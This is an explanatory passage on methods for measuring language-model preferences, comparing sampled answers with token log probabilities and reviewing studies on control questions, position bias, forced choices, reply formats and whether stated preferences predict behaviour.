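OpenAI's interface still has the necessary settings, but support varies by model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes log probabilities for every output token, up to 20 likely tokens at each position, and temperatures from 0 to 2. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they switch reasoning off. They can do that for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says they also can't do it for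 the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. If the same rule about settings applies to those two models, researchers can't get log probabilities from OpenAI's strongest models.

With the other three models, researchers can get log probabilities only for answers given without reasoning. GPT-6 Luna, for example, reasons at a medium level by default, so its log probabilities come from a different setting than the one most developers use. A study that compared them with replies sampled at the default setting could not separate the effect of reasoning from the difference between the two measures.

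OpenAI also withholds the reasoning text. *Reasoning models*, an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, describes an option to request a summary, but a summary can't replace the original text because the model's answer depended on the exact tokens it had written. Google's *Class*, a reference page for its client software, lists an option to request a model's thoughts, which are returned only when available.

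For closed reasoning models, counting answers is therefore usually the only option, and each answer can be expensive. OpenAI bills for hidden reasoning, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per reply. Its newer models also do not support the setting for returning several replies to one request, so 1,000 replies take 1,000 requests.

Open-weight reasoning models have none of these restrictions. For example, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss models produce a raw reasoning trace that developers can read. A researcher who runs such a model can set the temperature, look for the pivot in the trace and read the full distribution there.

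## Does either number show what the model prefers?

Suppose a model names the cello in 80% of replies when asked for its favourite instrument. The sample is large, a reader has checked the answers, and the averaged token probabilities agree with the count. A researcher might still draw any of four conclusions.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model tends to say "cello" in answer to this question. | The 80% |
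| The model ranks the cello above other instruments. | The cello wins under other wordings and in direct comparisons, and its lead depends on the question being about liking. |
| The model prefers the cello strongly. | The cello still wins when the alternative has some other advantage. |
| The model will act on this preference. | The model behaves differently when the cello is at stake. |

Either measure is enough for the claim about what the model outputs, since both measure how likely an output is. To support the claims about ranking, strength and action, a researcher has to compare results across several questions or situations. Sampling and log probabilities can both provide these results, but a more precise result for the original question can't replace the comparison.

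### Why a model might say "cello" 80% of the time

The model might choose the cello whenever it evaluates instruments, or it might write "cello" whenever a reply needs an instrument. Or fine-tuning might have taught it a stock sentence, such as "My favourite instrument is the cello", which it writes only when the question contains the word "favourite". Further questions can distinguish these explanations, as the invented rates below illustrate.

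| Question | Rate if it's a preference | Rate if it's a common word | Rate if it's a stock sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is your favourite instrument?" | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "Name an instrument." | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| "Which instrument do you like least?" | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| "Which instrument would you most like to hear tonight?" | 70% | 75% | 15% |

"Name an instrument" works as a control question because it allows the same answers without asking what the model likes. A high rate of "cello" answers to it makes the 80% weak evidence of a preference, since the model would probably have said "cello" anyway. The model could still have a preference, because it could prefer the cello and also name it by default.

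Parikh's prompts, such as "Name a tree", are all control questions in this sense. In 28 of his 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies from all the models combined. When he asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". So a rate of 80% is not unusual even for a question that has nothing to do with preference.

A word's general frequency is a poor substitute for a control question, so researchers have to measure a model's answering habits directly. Parikh compared the models' answers in 96 categories, and the top answer was also the one most frequent in ordinary text in only 14 of them. "Carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers, although "potato" is a more frequent word. If the models had picked answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of replies instead of 63%.

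### Comparison with a baseline model

The natural way to test whether fine-tuning gave a model a preference is to compare it with the same model before fine-tuning. The control question is still necessary, as another invented example shows.

| Question | Cello before fine-tuning | Cello after fine-tuning | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is your favourite instrument?" | 20% | 80% | 2.77 |
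| "Name an instrument." | 15% | 70% | 2.58 |

Most of the large change in the model's answers about favourites probably reflects a greater tendency to say "cello" in general, rather than a new preference, because the control answers changed almost as much.

The baseline should differ from the model under study only in the training of interest. Parikh examined three open training pipelines and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, caused the largest shift towards the answers other models give. Comparing the model with a base model would therefore mix the effects of ordinary instruction tuning with those of the cello training. A closer baseline is a copy of the same instruction-tuned model, fine-tuned on similar text that doesn't mention instruments.

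Another way to check a measure is to give a model a known preference and see whether the measure recovers it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then closely matched those levels. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the training directly set the log odds of choices between labelled investments, and the same risk aversion might not appear in a free reply.

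### Reversed orders and identical options

Position can also produce an apparent preference. Suppose the model has to choose between "A: the cello" and "B: the piano", and it picks the cello 80% of the time. With the order reversed, it picks the cello only 40% of the time. It has therefore chosen label A in 80% of replies under one order and 60% under the other. Buchanan and Foster remove the label's advantage by taking half the difference between the two log odds:

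$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{rev}}(A)}{P_{\text{rev}}(B)}\right]$$

Here the log odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the corrected value is 0.49, which corresponds to a 62% preference for the cello. The correction assumes that label A has the same advantage in both orders.

Buchanan and Foster also gave models a choice between two identical investments, so any lean towards one must come from its label or position. On average, Llama 3.1 8B gave the favoured label 58% of the two labels' combined probability, while Qwen 3 14B gave it 99.95%. Six of the seven open-weight models leaned towards the first option. A model can therefore give one option a probability close to 1 without preferring it.

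Mazeika and colleagues interpret this behaviour as a model's way of representing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. If a model picks A in both orders, averaging the orders gives a 50–50 result. Their utility models fitted the choices much better after this averaging, but averaging would also cancel a simple bias towards the first label, so the better fit doesn't establish their interpretation. Either way, a result from only one order can't distinguish a strong preference from indifference.

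### The case for probabilities

Linguistics has a well-known argument for measuring probabilities instead of asking questions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested what six early models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families knew about English. In the direct method, they compared the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In the prompted method, they asked the model which of the two sentences was better and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

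They made similar comparisons for three other tasks: judging one sentence at a time, predicting the last word of a sentence, and choosing the more plausible of two endings, such as "arrow" or "interview" for "The archer released the". The direct method nearly always gave the best results. Prompted answers agreed less with the direct measurements as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

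Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They suggest that a model's probabilities correspond to what linguists call competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language. Its answers to prompts correspond to performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion.

Results from newer models complicate the argument. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared direct probability measurements with models' answers to questions, using 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately by direct probability, while larger ones did better when asked. Both methods were fairly accurate, but their agreement on individual items was only about 0.25 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum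 of 1.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than another model's. They found no such advantage once they controlled for how similar the models were. For instance, a model's answers predicted the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random starting point about as well as its own. If the same is true of preferences, a model that writes "I strongly prefer the cello" may not be reporting anything about its own token probabilities.

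### From grammar to preferences

Hu and Levy's results don't favour log probabilities over sampling, because both of their methods use token probabilities. They compared the probability of a sentence with the probability of an answer about that sentence. "What is your favourite instrument?" is a prompted question in their terms, whether the researcher counts cellos in the replies or measures the probability of "Cello" at the first token.

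The nearest equivalent of their direct method would be to measure the probability of "cello" in ordinary text, perhaps after "She opened the case and took out her". But that probability would reflect how likely a cello is in such a scene, which isn't a preference either.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why sentence probabilities work for grammar at all. They treat the probability of a string $s$ as a sum over the ways a writer could have produced it:

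$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

where $m$ is the message the writer wants to convey and $g$ records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. A sentence can be probable because it is grammatical or because its message is common. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical. To isolate grammar, the two sentences have to convey nearly the same message, as the versions with "has studied" and "have studied" do.

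Hu and colleagues' tests on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs largely fit this account. On matched English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much less well when the researchers pooled all the sentences, with an AUC of at most 0.75. GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

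"My favourite instrument is the cello" and "My favourite instrument is the piano" mean different things, so they can't form a matched pair. The piano may score higher because more people play it and write about it. A preference study can come closest to a matched pair by keeping the answer the same and changing one feature of the question, as control questions and reversed orders do.

Answers about grammar can also be checked against linguists' labels. Hu and Levy could call the direct method better because its results matched those labels more often. No such labels exist for a model's preferences, so if sampling favours the cello and first-token probabilities favour the piano, we can't check which is right in the same way.

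Output probabilities may not be the best guide to grammar either. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probabilities did. String probabilities were better at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones.

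Hu and Levy's warning about negative results also applies to preferences. A model that replies "I don't have favourites" may still consistently choose the cello over the piano when it has to pick one.

### Does a higher probability mean a stronger preference?

Economists often describe choices with a random utility model, in which each option has a value plus random noise and a person picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token with the softmax function is mathematically equivalent to this, with logits as the values and temperature as the scale of the noise. On this view, a larger gap between two logits means a stronger preference.

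Logits have no common unit across models. Buchanan and Foster used each model's choices to estimate how much its logits changed with the value of an investment. An advantage worth one percentage point of expected return added 1.48 to the log odds in Gemma 4 31B but 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from an even choice, this would raise Gemma's probability of picking the better investment to 81% and Llama's to 51%. Two models with equally strong preferences, measured in returns, could therefore give very different percentages.

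The strength of a preference can also change within one model. When Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both others, the odds between the original two often shifted, although the addition should have been irrelevant. On their index, where 1 means no change, the 12 models scored from 0.12 to 0.92. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The models' rankings were much more consistent. All 12 gave the higher probability to any investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk.

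Trhlik and colleagues found the same contrast when they asked models to make comparisons during different tasks. Five models compared 50 outcomes, such as sums of money and lives saved, in a neutral setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the implied exchange rate between two outcomes was typically 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another.

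Some rankings also changed between settings. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, but it did so for none of them in the neutral setting. The overall correlation can therefore be high even when the comparison a researcher cares about reverses.

### Known distributions

Token probabilities can fail to match even a distribution that the prompt specifies, which is a reason to doubt that they reliably measure degrees of belief or preference. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' probabilities for the heads and tails tokens were badly calibrated. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

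Meister and colleagues then asked models to reproduce the survey answers of groups such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's distribution of answers and the group's, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

| Method | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |
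| GPT-4, token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 |
| GPT-4, a written list of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.363 |

GPT-4's raw token probabilities were worse than a uniform guess, largely because they concentrated on one or two answers. Temperature scaling, which doesn't change the order of the answers, halved the error. This suggests GPT-4's probabilities were more useful for ranking the answers than for estimating their shares. Scaling reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.495 to 0.469.

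These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they concern the simulation of people. A model that gives the same answer every time simulates a divided population poorly, but that answer could still accurately measure the model's own stated preference. The coin test is more relevant here because it shows the same kind of over-concentration as Gu and colleagues' digit lists, but for a single answer rather than a list.

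*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same problem in sampled answers. The paper tested six specified distributions with more than one possible answer, using 200 replies for each at a temperature of 1. The most common answer made up 98.7% of replies on average. When the prompt switched the larger share from A to B, the model's usual answer also changed to B, but its replies never came close to the requested 30–70 split.

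Counting replies can also exaggerate a slight preference. If a model told to choose an option 70% of the time chooses it in nearly every reply, it may do the same with an option it only slightly prefers.

### When the model doesn't have to choose

A forced choice can produce a ranking even if the model would decline to rank the options if allowed. Mahajan and colleagues studied this with 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. Each of 24 models first compared pairs of values in the abstract, which gave a stated ranking. It then chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, which gave what they call a revealed ranking. The model only wrote its choices and didn't have to carry them out.

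When both parts required a choice, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. When the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers such as "depends", every model gave them at least 48% of the time. Leaving these answers out of the stated ranking raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B to about 0.7.

Forced answers to weak or undecided comparisons probably added noise to the ranking. Similarly, a model may pick one option 80% of the time when forced to choose, even though it would usually have answered "depends" if allowed.

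The higher correlation can rest on very few choices. The 16 values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them makes only 12 decisive choices from which to rank all the values. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices remained.

A model that gives a neutral answer isn't always indifferent. Instruction tuning may have taught it to say "it depends" whenever a question mentions values. A control comparison with an obvious answer, such as whether honesty matters more than the colour of a folder, would help reveal this habit.

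Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models it consistently moved them further away.

### Short and long answers

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked whether a model expresses the same values in a brief choice as in a long reply. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short format, the model chose an action, and the researchers inferred its preferences from the values linked to that action. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and values that appeared earlier scored higher.

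Preferences from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Instruction tuning and other alignment training modestly improved the agreement. Preferences based on 5 arguments also differed from those based on 10 or 20, which agreed better with each other.

Part of the gap between short and long answers may come from the scoring, because a value's rating depends on which action wins in the short format and on where the value appears in a list in the long format. But the long replies were all scored the same way, so scoring can't explain why their results changed with the number of arguments. Random variation probably contributed for OLMo 7B, whose repeated long replies to the same dilemmas were inconsistent. The other instruction-tuned models gave more consistent replies when repeated.

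A one-word answer of "cello" may be a poor guide to which instrument the model would praise most in an essay. A first-token probability has the same limitation, since it is also specific to one reply format.

### Will the model act on it?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or the survival of different animals, and used the choices to fit a ranking for each model. The rankings were coherent, correctly predicting 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

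The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked in its top third and one with an outcome from its bottom third. Three model judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. The entry for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

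The judges could detect differences in quality. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to make a strong effort, the entries won 76.8% of comparisons. The models also responded to the sponsor's cause in some cases. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no sponsor. These results make it unlikely that the tasks were too insensitive to show an effect of preference.

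But the experiment tests only one kind of action. A model that writes equally well for any acceptable cause, or that doesn't treat the competition as real, may still follow its preferences when it has to choose between two options. Jaipersaud and Creager found a close match between labels and tool calls in that kind of choice.

Economic games provide evidence about models' choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers outside the games, then predicted the outcome of each game's final round, when players have no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environmental outcome varied by game and model.

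Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A stated preference may therefore predict what a model recommends or refuses without predicting how well it performs tasks.
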